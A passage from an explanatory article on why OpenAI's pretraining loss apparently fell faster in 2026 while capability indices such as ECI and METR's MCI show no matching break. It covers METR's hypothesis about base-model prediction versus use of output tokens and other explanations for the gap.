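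The largest training runs usually take three to four months by outside estimates, and gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That is enough time for one or more larger runs, which may have overlapped. gw considers this the default explanation but does not insist that it happened.

The two companies' curves give this account some support. After Anthropic published its series, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that part of the difference comes from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat while Anthropic's kept falling. A company without a backlog would have less to catch up on, so the break in its curve would be smaller. The levels of the two curves cannot be compared because each company measures loss on its own code.

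If gw is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki expects the opposite, since he thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A few more models should help distinguish these views. Neither outcome would settle how much ability a given reduction in loss brings.

#### The missing break in measures of ability

If loss tracked ability closely, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in benchmark scores. According to Techkoll, METR sees no break at that time in ECI or in its own Capability Index (MCI). On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than METR's full reports.

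They hypothesize that benchmark scores depend on how well the base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for example to reason step by step. Better use of tokens can raise scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. They think the balance between the two factors has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly.

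Suppose OpenAI's models gained 15 index points per year in 2025, with 2 from better base models and 13 from better use of tokens. If the split in 2026 were 9 and 6, the total would still be 15, so the loss would show a sharp break but the index would not. The 2025 split fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 well, since the loss stayed the same while the use of reasoning changed a great deal. The 2026 split requires progress in using tokens to have slowed just as pretraining sped up, which nobody has yet shown.

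A different explanation is that industry-wide trends hide changes at individual companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates ECI by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. An index of the best model from any company could therefore miss a recent acceleration at OpenAI alone.

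It may also be too early to see a break in the trend. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the frontier had sped up by half in February 2026, from 16.6 to about 25 points per year, it would be only about 6 points above the old trend after nine months. With so few new models, that difference would be hard to distinguish from noise, although a sevenfold acceleration in ability would be obvious.

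One way to test METR's hypothesis is to score models when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If better base models are driving progress in 2026, the trend in these scores should show a break. If it doesn't, the faster fall in loss on OpenAI's code has probably brought less additional ability than the loss curve suggests.
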